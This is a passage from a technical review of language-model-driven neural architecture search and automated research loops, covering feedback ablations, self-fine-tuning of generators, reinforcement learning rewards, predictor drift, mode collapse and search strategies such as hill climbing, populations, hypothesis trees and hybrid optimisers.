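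The same study shows why a placebo is necessary. Compared with plain resampling, real feedback lowered the result by 6.1 points for the first model and raised it by 2.7 for the second. This difference came almost entirely from the longer prompt and the rough progress signal, but without the placebo it would look like evidence that only the second model can use feedback.

*FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled past outcomes in a system that combines a language model with a statistical optimiser. True feedback gave a slightly better final result and shuffled feedback gave faster early progress, but neither difference was clear over six seeds. This was also a weak test of feedback, because the optimiser still received the true history.

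In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model guides the choice of protein variants to measure. With repeated feedback, the search scored an average of 0.391 on a normalised scale of how well it recovered the best variants. It scored 0.390 when the model made a single recommendation at the start, and 0.380 with a simple greedy rule instead of a language model. The averages cover 36 collections of protein measurements and three seeds.

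These results show that a loop can include detailed feedback and improve over time even though little of the improvement comes from the details. Feedback could still have a small benefit that falls within the confidence intervals, and protein variants and software tests differ from neural networks.

### Inheriting code and reading feedback

Best-of-many sampling is not always enough. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) has a language model write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Sampling from a fixed prompt gained little after the first few draws, while evolution from earlier programs kept improving. However, the evolving runs had both scores and good programs to modify, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

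Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, separated them in 1,750 runs on prompts and short Python functions. Some runs made every proposal an edit of the original version, and others always edited the best version so far. The researchers combined each approach with different kinds of feedback, with at most 8 evaluations for a prompt and 12 for a function. Average accuracy on held-out examples over seven tasks was as follows:

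| Version to edit | Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 51.5% |
| Original | Four failed examples | 63.3% |
| Original | Summary of all failures, with answers | 78.9% |
| Best so far | Four failed examples | 94.6% |
| Best so far | Summary of all failures, with answers | 92.8% |

Building on the best version mattered more than the amount of feedback, and raised accuracy by 31 points when the prompt included four failures. It also made the full summary unnecessary, because once a version had solved some cases, the next four failures came from the cases that remained. Using a larger model to write the proposals didn't help in the three tasks where this was tested.

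Feedback can make results worse by narrowing the generator's focus. In a task that required a function to read durations in several formats, runs that edited the original did worse with four failures in the prompt (56%) than with no feedback (63%). The model wrote code for the formats in the examples and left out others it would have handled without them.

The wording of the request can matter as much as the feedback. In a task where the model had to discover the names of 12 categories, many prompts left out names that earlier feedback had revealed. Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the model to copy every fact of this kind into the new version, and accuracy rose from 37% to 86%. In another task, where the original prompt already contained all the category names, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points.

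These tasks favour accumulation more than network design does. Each failure came with the correct answer, so a version could accumulate facts one at a time. An accuracy of 61.3% doesn't indicate what the network should look like. The experiment also has no runs that edit the best version without feedback, so it can't show how much improvement inheritance alone would produce.

Yang and Shi cite their earlier audit of 27 systems that improve recommendation and ranking code, which found that none had been compared with an equal-budget random search or with restarts from the original code. A suitable test of a loop like that of Gu and colleagues would compare four versions of the prompt: the first prompt alone, the first prompt with the incumbent's code, the same with the true memory added, and the same with a memory whose outcomes have been shuffled. All four versions would get the same number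 of attempts and store their best network outside the prompt. At 18 GPU-hours per campaign, three seeds per version would take 216 GPU-hours, or nine days on one consumer graphics card.

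## Training the generator on its own successes

A loop can train the generator on its results instead of adding more of them to the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, the loop keeps the candidates that scored well and trains the generator to make their code more probable. With reinforcement learning, which Zoph and Le used to train their controller, the generator also learns from the failures.

Most of these systems fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Duvvuri and colleagues added about 35 million weights this way, roughly 0.5% of the generator's total.

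### Twenty-two cycles on CIFAR-10

In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte put a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters through 22 cycles of supervised fine-tuning. They began with 849 distinct networks from LEMUR, each paired with two task descriptions to give 1,698 training examples. In every cycle they fine-tuned the model, had it write candidate networks from a fixed prompt, and trained each valid candidate for one epoch. They then added the candidates that reached 40% accuracy and passed a novelty filter to the training examples for the next cycle.

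| Cycle | Validity rate | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy | Share reaching 40% | Networks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 28.1% | 47.8% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 32.0% | 29.9% | 49.1% | 6.8% | 9 |
| 10 | 53.8% | 37.7% | 55.5% | 38.0% | 18 |
| 15 | 66.8% | 47.4% | 58.6% | 80.7% | 34 |
| 18 | 59.1% | 51.0% | 64.0% | 96.8% | 38 |
| 22 | 41.8% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 92.9% | 30 |

Mean accuracy and the share of networks above the threshold both peaked in cycle 18. (The 2.0% for cycle 1 is probably an error, since one of 22 valid networks is 4.5%, as the paper reports elsewhere.) The loop added 455 networks in all, about a fifth of the final 2,153 examples.

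The threshold is modest, since Khalid and colleagues report that simple convolutional networks typically reach 35% to 45% under the same one-epoch protocol. So the generator went from rarely matching an ordinary small network to nearly always doing so, provided its code ran.

The validity rate, the share of generated files whose code ran, peaked at 74.5% in cycle 14 and ended at 41.8%, slightly below where it started. Multiplying it by the share above the threshold gives the proportion of all generated files that were useful, which was 2% in cycle 1, 57% in cycle 18 and 39% in cycle 22. The last four cycles therefore made the generator worse by this measure. Khalid and colleagues suggest that it had specialised in accurate designs at the expense of variety in its code.

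The best accuracy is harder to compare across cycles because the number of samples changed. The first cycle had 50 candidates. From cycle 11 onward, the loop kept sampling until it had at least 30 acceptable new networks. More samples raise the expected best accuracy even if the generator is no better. For example, if accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 25 networks is on average 9.8 points above the mean and the best of 100 is 12.5 points above it. More samples don't raise the expected mean, so the rise in the mean is better evidence of learning.

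It is less clear what the generator learned from. Khalid and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the loop removed, and averaged the results over all cycles:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Share reaching 40% | New networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 42.3% | 51.1% | 455 |
| No novelty filter | 42.0% | 50.0% | 220 |
| No accuracy threshold | 38.5% | 34.0% | 470 |
| No repeated fine-tuning | 28.1% | 4.5% | 1 |

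The full loop's mean was 14 points above that of the version without repeated fine-tuning. Without the accuracy threshold, the difference was 10 points, so most of the improvement came without any selection for accuracy. Training on code that runs may be enough to produce it, or the generator may have benefited from more rounds of training on the LEMUR networks. A run with 22 rounds of fine-tuning on those networks alone would distinguish between these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. The last row isn't such a run, because its figures are those of cycle 1 and so appear to come from the same 50 candidates.

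Khalid and colleagues estimate the total computing time at 90 to 266 GPU-hours on a consumer graphics card, or 5 to 15 times as much as one of Gu and colleagues' campaigns with frozen weights.

### What the novelty filter measures

The filter splits each program into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and collects every run of ten consecutive tokens. It then compares two programs by the Jaccard similarity of their sets of runs, A and B:

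$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In a small example, the tokens are layer names and each run is two tokens long. The network conv, norm, relu, pool, linear contains the runs conv-norm, norm-relu, relu-pool and pool-linear. Without the pooling layer, it contains conv-norm, norm-relu and relu-linear. The two networks share two of the five distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.4.

The loop rejects a candidate if its similarity to any training example, or to any earlier candidate from the same cycle, exceeds 0.9. For programs of equal length, a similarity of 0.9 means that about 95% of their runs match. A few small edits are enough to get a copy past this filter, because one token belongs to up to ten runs. A program of 500 tokens has 491 runs. If they are all different, changing one number leaves 481 shared runs out of 501, a similarity of 0.96, and the filter rejects the copy. Changing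 three numbers in separate places leaves 461 out of 521, or 0.88, and the filter accepts it.

Renaming a variable that occurs three times would have the same effect without changing the network. The filter would also reject a change of one number from 2 to 20, even though that can turn a shallow network into a deep one. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The filter catches more than the hash test described earlier, which finds only copies that differ in spacing, but neither compares the computations that the networks perform.

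Within these limits, the filter more than doubled the number of distinct programs the loop collected, with almost no change in accuracy. Khalid and colleagues also argue that the search was still expanding, because the number of accepted networks rose from 1 in cycle 1 to 40 in cycle 17. But from cycle 11 the loop kept sampling until it had at least 30, so the later counts partly reflect that target.

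A better measure would be the share of accurate candidates that pass the filter. The published figures allow an estimate for cycle 18, when 96.81% of valid networks reached the accuracy threshold. That percentage is possible only with 94 or more valid networks, so there were at least 91 accurate ones, and the loop accepted 38. More than half of the accurate networks were apparently near-copies of networks the loop already had. The low sampling temperature of 0.2 probably contributed to this.

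The range of accuracies also seems to have shrunk. The best network was 19.7 points above the mean in cycle 1, 13.0 in cycle 18 and 8.1 in cycle 22, even though the later cycles had more chances to produce an outlier.

Khalid and colleagues describe four of the accepted networks in detail: two plain stacks of convolutions, a very small network with a single block, and a network with residual connections. The four differ in structure, but all are familiar kinds of design. The paper suggests that the generator arrived at residual connections through feedback. A simpler explanation is that it copied them from the LEMUR examples, which already included residual networks.

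The residual network also appears to break the prompt's limit of 500,000 parameters, because connecting its 128 channels to a hidden layer of 4,096 units takes 524,288 weights. The rules for accepting a network covered only validity, accuracy and novelty, so fine-tuning on accepted networks can teach the generator to ignore the limit.

### Training on improvements

*Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* trains the generator on comparisons instead of on good networks alone. It searches only over layer widths, in a fixed type of network for CIFAR-100. A program finds pairs of networks in LEMUR in which the second scored higher than the first. Each training prompt contains the first network's code and accuracy, with an instruction to write a network that reaches the second's accuracy. The target output is the second network's code. After this training, the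 loop can give the generator any baseline and request a higher score, and successful improvements provide new pairs.

Only 20 of 220 candidates were valid. The best one-epoch accuracy rose from 25.0% to 31.1%, and the mean rose from 22.6% for nine early networks to 27.3% for four late ones. In a permutation test, such a difference in means had a 0.8% probability of arising by chance. However, four networks is a very small sample, and the study has no comparison with random changes of width.

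Mean accuracy rose much less in a larger run. Uzun, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs*, generated 2,000 candidates over eight cycles and obtained 462 valid CIFAR-100 networks. Mean accuracy was 21.2% in the first cycle and 21.6% in the last, and a straight line fitted to the eight means rises by about 0.1 percentage points per cycle (p = 0.043). The best network of the first cycle reached 31.4%, so one larger batch matched the best result of the entire earlier search.

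The best score rose to 36.8% in the seventh cycle, then fell to 30.7% in the eighth. The average of the top five scores in each cycle also rose, which is better evidence of improvement than a single high score. Uzun and colleagues caution that the maximum depends on the number of samples and that they ran the search only once.

The winning designs may be less new than they seem. Uzun and colleagues describe a pattern of moderately wide early layers, a wide middle and narrower late layers. Their second-best network has widths of 64, 192, 384 and 256, with all but the first repeated over several layers. PyTorch's standard AlexNet has the same widths in the same order, and the best network differs mainly in widening 384 to 724. The first study had added 1,129 AlexNet variants to the database to teach the generator valid code. The generator probably learned the pattern from them and then found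 a useful change to it.

### Rewards from real training runs

NNGPT also has a reinforcement learning mode, in which a program removes the layer definitions from LEMUR networks and the generator fills them in. In the LEMUR 2 paper, Uzun and colleagues describe a reward of −1 for failing validation, 0.2 for each stage passed (compiling, processing dummy data and training), plus the gain in accuracy over a baseline. A network that passes all three stages and matches the baseline gets 0.60, and one that beats the baseline by 5 percentage points gets 0.65. Matching the baseline instead of failing validation therefore raises the reward by 1.6, compared with 0.05 for a further 5 points of accuracy.

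The training method, GRPO, reduces this imbalance somewhat because it compares each candidate with others written for the same prompt. If none of them fails, small differences in accuracy determine which ones become more probable, but even one failure outweighs these differences.

Kochnev and colleagues tested 32 networks from this mode after one epoch of training. Their average accuracy was 98.8% on MNIST and 81.5% on SVHN, but 1.6% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1%. The researchers compared them with AlexNet variants, which are a different type of network, so even the good results can't be credited to reinforcement learning. They call the study diagnostic.

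Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, to propose ideas for two tasks: training a small language model to a lower loss in 25 minutes, and improving a method for teaching a model mathematics. Another program implemented and ran each idea. On the first task, each round tested 128 ideas at once on eight GPUs each, using 1,024 GPUs in total.

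The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best reward in each round, which matters more to a search, showed no clear upward trend. The rise in the average may not reflect better ideas. On the first task, the reward is 1 divided by the final loss, or 0 if the code fails, and the unmodified program would score 0.307. The average rose from 0.194 to 0.246, which would also happen if every working idea only matched the unmodified program's score and the share of working ideas grew from 63% to 80%.

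Si and colleagues also put earlier results into the prompts of stronger models without changing any weights. The best accuracy this achieved on the mathematics task was 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the original method. The models differed, so this doesn't show that prompting is better in general, but it does show that reinforcement learning missed possible improvements on this task.

### Predicted experiments as a training signal

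The compute needed for real rewards rises quickly with the size of the networks. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for a 486-million-parameter model that takes about 45 GPU-hours to train. Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 starting points per update and 8 proposals per starting point needs 25,600 results, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours.

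Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of these runs with predictions. GPT-6 Sol, a commercial language model, reads a set of real experimental records and predicts how much each proposal would improve on a reference recipe. The prediction becomes the reward for Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller model that writes the proposals. Three times during training, the system runs the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the measured results to the records. It used 200 real experiments in total.

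On new tasks with standard language models, the trained model's proposals improved the score by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, measured in real runs. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol improved it by 0.007, and those from the untrained Qwen model made it worse by 0.008. Tasks with one type of model, Qwen3, made up 12 of the 60 test cases but contributed about 79% of the trained model's total gain. On the other 48, its average gain was 0.0044, compared with 0.0031 for GPT-6 Sol.

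The predictions become unreliable if nobody checks them against real runs. At first, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. With regular tests, it still ranked 61% correctly at step 128. When its records stayed fixed, the figure fell to 37%, worse than guessing, because training kept favouring proposals that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor rated one change to the optimiser as helpful, but the change did harm in a real run. Without new measurements, the change's share of the proposals for the affected type of model grew from 30% to 79%. After the first real test entered the records, the share fell to 8%.

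Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model only on successes, using the 114 past proposals that had improved on their reference recipes. On the standard language models, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. Its proposals raised the score by 0.023 bits per byte, where lower is better. The examples came from a curated library rather than the model's own output, so the method differs slightly from that of Khalid and colleagues. The result still shows that a small set of successful examples can teach a model to repeat changes that worked elsewhere without teaching it when they apply.

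### How the generator narrows

Si and colleagues report the clearest case of narrowing. At the start of reinforcement learning, 51 of 128 proposals for the first task used one of two common ideas, a different normalisation layer or averaging the weights over time. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 used one of them. The written reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. Proposals with longer reasoning had failed more often, perhaps because they were more complicated, so training favoured simple ideas that reliably ran.

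*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes such narrowing by itself, even without sampling error. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number θ for each possible outcome o, and a higher number makes that outcome more probable. Training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_o}{dt}=p(o)\,\bigl(r(o)-\bar r\bigr)$$

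where p is the outcome's current probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward. Take two ideas that both earn a reward of 1, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, while everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the first idea's number grows at a rate of 0.20 and the second's at 0.05. The two are equally good, but the common one pulls further ahead.

Lin and colleagues counter this by giving a bonus to proposals whose type of change is rare within their group and ranking repeated proposals below all valid new ones. Si and colleagues tried a penalty for similarity, saw no clear gain in the first rounds and then stopped the test. In supervised loops, the novelty filter and the original LEMUR examples work against narrowing but don't prevent it, as the near-copies in cycle 18 show. Training for too long is a separate danger. When Kochnev and colleagues fine-tuned a small model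 to write hyperparameters, 88% of its answers were valid after 15 epochs and none after 25.

A generator can also learn the bias of the proxy score. In the larger study of channel widths, networks with more of their weights in the late, low-resolution layers tended to have higher one-epoch accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.48). A generator trained on the highest-scoring networks will learn to put weights there. That may be a good design rule, or it may only help a network learn quickly at the start. Uzun and colleagues trained none of the 462 networks for longer than one epoch, so their results don't show which. The earlier comparisons with full training gave mixed evidence on whether one-epoch rankings last.

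Once such a bias is in the weights, it affects every later candidate. Uzun and colleagues limit this by starting each cycle's fine-tuning from a fresh copy of the original model. If full training later shows that some of the winners were poor, the loop can remove them from the examples so that the next generator doesn't train on them.

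## Choosing what to build on next

Each loop needs a way to choose which existing network the generator edits next. The choice matters because most edits produce a network close to the original. NNGPT can build on any strong entry in its database, while autoresearch and the loop of Gu and colleagues always build on a single incumbent. Other systems keep a population of networks, organise their attempts in a tree, or use a classical optimiser for part of the search.

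### Keep-if-better and how it gets stuck

The simplest rule takes only a few lines:

```
incumbent = starting_network
best = evaluate(incumbent)
while budget remains:
    candidate = generate(incumbent, memory)
    score = evaluate(candidate)       # minus infinity after a failure
    if score > best:
        incumbent, best = candidate, score
    memory.add(candidate, score)
```

This is hill climbing. The incumbent's measured score never falls, and the loop has to store only one network. However, the rule rejects every step that lowers the score, even if that step is half of a good change. Suppose the incumbent trains with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, and that Adam would do better but needs a smaller rate. With invented accuracies, the four combinations are:

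| | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 61.3% (incumbent) | 55.0% |
| Adam | 58.0% | **66.0%** |

Either change alone lowers accuracy, so the loop rejects both and never reaches 66.0%. The current network is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than every network one edit away but is not the best one available.

A language model can escape by making both changes in one edit. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which tunes the prompts, tools and settings of a personal assistant, points out that the usual analysis of hill climbing assumes small, fixed steps, whereas a language model can change several parts at once. In its experiments, greedy search with a language model beat evolutionary search. Escape isn't guaranteed, because the model still has to propose the right combination. Most models have learned that Adam usually needs a smaller learning rate, but they are less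 likely to predict an interaction that nobody has written about.

Some models also take steps that are too small. Ferreira and colleagues tested an agent that saw the best configuration so far and chose new values for the 14 settings of the autoresearch script. With a model of 0.8 billion parameters, its successive proposals were only 0.06 apart on average, with each setting scaled from 0 to 1. The proposals of the two LLAMBO versions, which used the same model, were about 1.3 apart. After some 340 trials, the agent's best score averaged 0.9908 bits per byte, hardly better than the starting script's 0.991. The LLAMBO versions reached 0.9873 and 0.9894, although more than half of their trials ran out of memory.

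*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found similar behaviour when language models acted as general-purpose optimisers. They searched greedily and covered little of the space. This worked on functions with many good solutions, but on physical tasks with isolated optima the models did worse than CMA-ES, a classical optimiser.

### Accepting a worse candidate or starting afresh

Simulated annealing changes one line of the pseudocode. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse candidate with probability

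$$P=\exp\left(\frac{s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{current}}}{T}\right)$$

where the s's are the two scores and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At a temperature of 3 points, the switch to Adam in the example, which costs 3.3 points, has a 33% chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 1 point, the chance is about 4%. If the loop accepts the switch, lowering the learning rate is then an ordinary improvement.

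*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) tested whether sometimes accepting a worse candidate helps when a language model makes the proposals. On a task that required rules for classifying breast tumours, keep-if-better averaged 95.9% test accuracy over three runs. Simulated annealing averaged 94.1%, even though it ran for twice as many rounds. The difference is about two of the 114 test cases. Annealing also started at a very permissive temperature, at which a candidate that misclassified one more validation case had an 85% chance of acceptance.

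Li's explanation is that a language model proposes only conventional designs, and that this narrow region usually has a single peak. If so, the search has no lower peak to get stuck on, and accepting worse candidates only wastes evaluations. Two of three runs that tuned an image classifier support this, because they ended with identical values for all 16 settings. The third run doesn't support it, because it kept SGD while the other two switched to AdamW. It finished at 84.1% test accuracy, slightly below its starting 84.5%, while the others reached 85.8%. Running the search again would have solved the problem in this case.

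These searches stopped after two consecutive rounds without an accepted change, and most lasted fewer than seven rounds. Their results support using keep-if-better for short searches that tune familiar settings. They can't show whether it still works after several hundred rounds, when the obvious improvements are gone.

A long campaign can also get stuck because of the agent's own history. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes a method that clears the agent's context and working files and keeps only the best candidate. Fork-and-Flush, a related system, starts several fresh sessions but lets them inherit all the files. Clearing the context and files could have rescued the DeepSeek campaign of Gu and colleagues that ended in 1,970 consecutive errors. However, it also erases the agent's record of failures, so the agent may repeat them.

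### Keeping several candidates

The loop can keep a population of networks, say ten, so that it doesn't depend on one incumbent. It chooses one as the parent, has the generator produce a changed version (a mutation), and may replace a weaker member with the result. In the example, the Adam network that scored 58.0% can stay in the population until a later mutation lowers its learning rate. The loop can also combine two parents, which is called crossover.

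*GEAR* (2026) applies this to autoresearch. For each member of its population, it stores the training code, score, size, memory use, parents, and a short description of what the member tried. It also records how often each member has been a parent and how much its children improved on it, so the search can move away from a member whose children no longer improve on it. For crossover, the agent starts from one parent's code and adds one coherent idea from the other. This is easier with a language model than with older genetic algorithms, which exchanged pieces of code regardless of what they did.

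Keeping a population of parents divides the experiments among them. In a night of 100 experiments, ten parents get an average of ten edits each, whereas a single incumbent gets all 100. If one line of development is clearly the best, most of the edits to the others are wasted.

### Trees of hypotheses

Arbor, the system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, stores ideas as well as programs. Nodes near the root of its tree describe broad directions, such as changing the learning-rate schedule, and the leaves describe specific changes to test. Each node has a hypothesis, a link to the code and its score, and an "insight", a short statement of the lesson from the result.

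A coordinating agent reads the tree, adds hypotheses under a promising node and picks some to test. It can pick a hypothesis that is unlikely to score well if a failure would settle an open question. Other agents, called executors, each implement one hypothesis in a separate copy of the incumbent's code. An executor may fix its own bugs, but it may not switch to another hypothesis after a low score, because the new score would not test the hypothesis it was assigned. The coordinator records each result in the tree, revises the insights in the nodes above it, and prunes directions that the results have ruled out.

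Arbor reruns the leaf with the highest development score under a separate evaluation, and replaces the incumbent only if the leaf also wins there. On the autoresearch task, Arbor tested 150 hypotheses. Fifteen beat the starting program in development, and nine passed the separate evaluation and became part of the incumbent. This evaluation filters out some lucky results, but it is no longer strictly held out because Arbor repeatedly uses it to decide what to keep.

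Arbor lowered the final loss on this task from 1.098 to 1.028. Claude Code, a coding agent without the tree, reached 1.033 with the same model and 48-hour limit. The gap of 0.005 is about as large as the variation between repeated campaigns in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, so it is weak evidence that the tree helps.

Removing parts of Arbor had a larger effect on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions. The full system won a medal in 18 of them (82%), a version with a flat list instead of a tree in 14 (64%), and a version with a tree but no upward flow of insights in 12 (55%). The tree seems to help only if it also passes lessons from one branch to another. Written lessons did better here than in most of the feedback experiments in other fields, although the differences amount to only a handful of competitions.

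### Comparing the rules

*Auto-Research Arena* compared six such systems in October 2026 with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. All started from the autoresearch program and pursued nine separate goals, such as the fewest parameters or the shortest training time, and a candidate counted only if it scored below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search could use up to 100 ten-minute training runs.

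The simplest system, sequential search, is keep-if-better with one refinement. A candidate that exactly ties on the target can replace the incumbent if it is better on a secondary measure, such as bits per byte. The search gets four attempts at such sideways moves, and the count resets only when the target itself improves. Beam search keeps up to four programs, tests two changes to each, and then keeps the best four of the old and new programs together. The comparison also included GEAR, Arbor, AutoScientists (a team of cooperating agents) and Heuresis (which keeps an archive of deliberately varied programs). The ratings below are Elo scores, calculated from pairwise wins as in chess, and are comparable only within a column:

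| System | Opus 5: rating | Opus 5: mean runs used | GPT-6 Astra: rating | GPT-6 Astra: mean runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | **1729** | 85 | 1299 | 30 |
| Sequential search | 1688 | 88 | 1702 | 100 |
| Arbor | 1632 | 54 | 1460 | 15 |
| GEAR | 1622 | 100 | **1835** | 100 |
| Beam search | 1439 | 97 | 1423 | 96 |
| Heuresis | 1350 | 100 | 1281 | 87 |

Sequential search came second with both models, which supports Li's conclusion, this time on a harder task and over longer searches. Beam search did worse despite using almost its whole budget. It has to test eight candidates before it chooses again, so 99 candidates allow only about 12 rounds of building on earlier results, compared with up to 99 for sequential search.

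The other ranks are less reliable. AutoScientists fell from first to fifth when the model changed, but with GPT-6 Astra it used only 30 runs on average. Arbor used 15, so its rating partly reflects stopping early. Each rating also comes from one search per goal, with one random seed.

Final results don't show how quickly each system improved. With Opus 5, four of the systems reduced the training time needed to 270 seconds. GEAR took 12 runs to do this, Arbor 39, beam search 50 and Heuresis 99.

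A search can also build on ideas from several programs. The same researchers collected findings from all nine goals in a library and gave it to a new search that trained each candidate for one hour. The best design drew on ten entries from four of the systems and scored 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program at the same size. The researchers didn't run an equally long search without the library, so the library's contribution is unknown.

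### A fixed scaffold with interchangeable parts

Another approach uses the language model to define the options and a classical algorithm to choose among them. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, call their version AgentNAS. It has three phases:

1. The language model proposes complete networks with their training recipes. The evaluator trains each for 30% of its planned epochs, up to 160 networks in total, then trains the eight best fully. The winner on validation data becomes the seed.
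2. The language model turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
3. A classical algorithm searches for the best combination, with up to 160 more evaluations.

Most slots hold a whole block of layers, so any alternative is a sensible unit. Smaller "glue" slots between the blocks are empty by default, and the search can fill them with an extra operation such as a normalisation layer. Another slot multiplies the learning rate by a factor from 0.25 to 4, because a training recipe tuned for the seed may not suit a network of a different size. Twenty slots with eight alternatives each allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, networks. In an early trial, giving every operation its own slot allowed about 10⁹⁰.

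The default search algorithm, regularised evolution, keeps a population of 16, which starts with the seed, versions of it with one or two slots changed, and some random combinations. Because the search can mix parts from different slots, it tests interactions that a language model would have to guess.

AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from images to heart recordings and chess positions, but the seeds from phase 1 already beat the best published result on 10 of them, so the scaffold added few wins. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten random seeds. The slot search lowered the average error significantly on three, for example from 10.3% to 9.1% on a task built from tiled CIFAR-10 images, and the average error rose slightly on the other three. On two of those, the search had improved the validation score but not the test score.

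The ten-seed comparison also gives the slot search 160 extra evaluations, so a separate test with equal budgets is more informative. In that test, switching to the slot search when the language model stopped improving beat asking the model for more proposals on several combinations of task and model.

The alternatives in the slots mattered more than the search algorithm. Random choice and regularised evolution each won on three of six tasks. Similarly, reinforcement learning gained little over random choice in Zoph and colleagues' search. In one physics task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled the key slots with nearly equivalent options, so the search had nothing useful to find, while Claude Opus 4.6 included a lighter layer that the search selected. Weaker models sometimes wrote defective alternatives, so this method needs a more capable model than simply proposing designs does.

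*Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* restricts edits without a fixed scaffold. An edit that looks local can change several functions of a network at once, so the paper's system, SPARK, first chooses one function and then asks the language model to change only that one. The paper reports a 28.1-fold gain in sample efficiency on a task in which networks learn to imitate a graph-search algorithm. Restricting edits this way makes the cause of a gain easier to identify. However, SPARK can miss two changes that help only together, as in the SGD example, unless both belong to the function it chose.

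### Classical optimisers and Centaur

The most direct comparison between language models and classical optimisers is the one that Ferreira and colleagues ran on the autoresearch task in March 2026, with 24 hours and three random seeds for each of nine methods. Four of them use no language model:

- Random search picks settings at random.
- TPE splits past trials into a good group and the rest, and proposes values that are common in the first and rare in the second.
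- SMAC fits decision trees that predict the score from the settings.
- CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution and moves that distribution towards the better results.

Four others rely on a language model: the two LLAMBO versions, the agent that chooses 14 settings, and an agent that rewrites `train.py`. The ninth, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES. The table gives the best scores, averaged over seeds, for the leading methods with different models:

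| Method | Language model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.9739** |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9763 |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9766 |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.9826 |

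With the Qwen models, Centaur's lead over TPE is no larger than the variation in Centaur's scores between seeds, so the two are tied. With Opus 4.6, the lead is 0.0029, more than twice the standard deviation of Centaur's scores, so the advantage is probably real.

TPE ran out of memory in 11% of its trials and CMA-ES in 16%, compared with 48% and 61% for the two LLAMBO versions and 56% for random search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these failures mattered more than trying diverse settings.

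Lost time can't be the main reason, because a memory failure took under 30 seconds. In 24 hours, a method that fails in 56% of trials can still complete about 255 five-minute runs, and one that fails in 11% can complete about 285. A low failure rate more likely means that the method has learned which regions are good. But a low failure rate isn't enough for success, since the cautious 0.8-billion-parameter agent described earlier ran out of memory in only 16% of trials and still hardly improved.

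Centaur addresses a specific weakness. Language models had trouble keeping track of the search over many trials, while CMA-ES keeps track of it in three quantities:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2C)$$

Here x is the next set of settings, m is the current centre of the search, σ is the overall step size, and C is the covariance matrix, which records which settings should change together. For example, C can record that a larger batch size goes with a higher learning rate.

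In 30% of trials, Centaur lets the language model replace the proposal from CMA-ES. The prompt contains m, σ, a summary of C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It advises the model to stay near m when σ is small and to use its own knowledge of language models when σ is large.

In trial 136 of one run, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and an attention pattern in which every layer attends far back in the text. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and shortened every layer's attention range, which saves memory. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The result, 0.9837, was the run's best so far.

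In the same run, the language model made 88 of the 275 proposals and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7% compared with 10% for CMA-ES. The model may help mainly by making the search steadier, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 with CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with the larger Qwen model. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the model's proposals stop unlucky runs from drifting, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of variation.

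Results got worse when the language model had too much control. Shares between 10% and 50% gave scores of 0.974 to 0.977 with both Qwen models (lower is better), but a share of 80% gave 0.985 with the smaller model and 0.990 with the larger. Most of these settings had only two seeds, too few to show which share is best.

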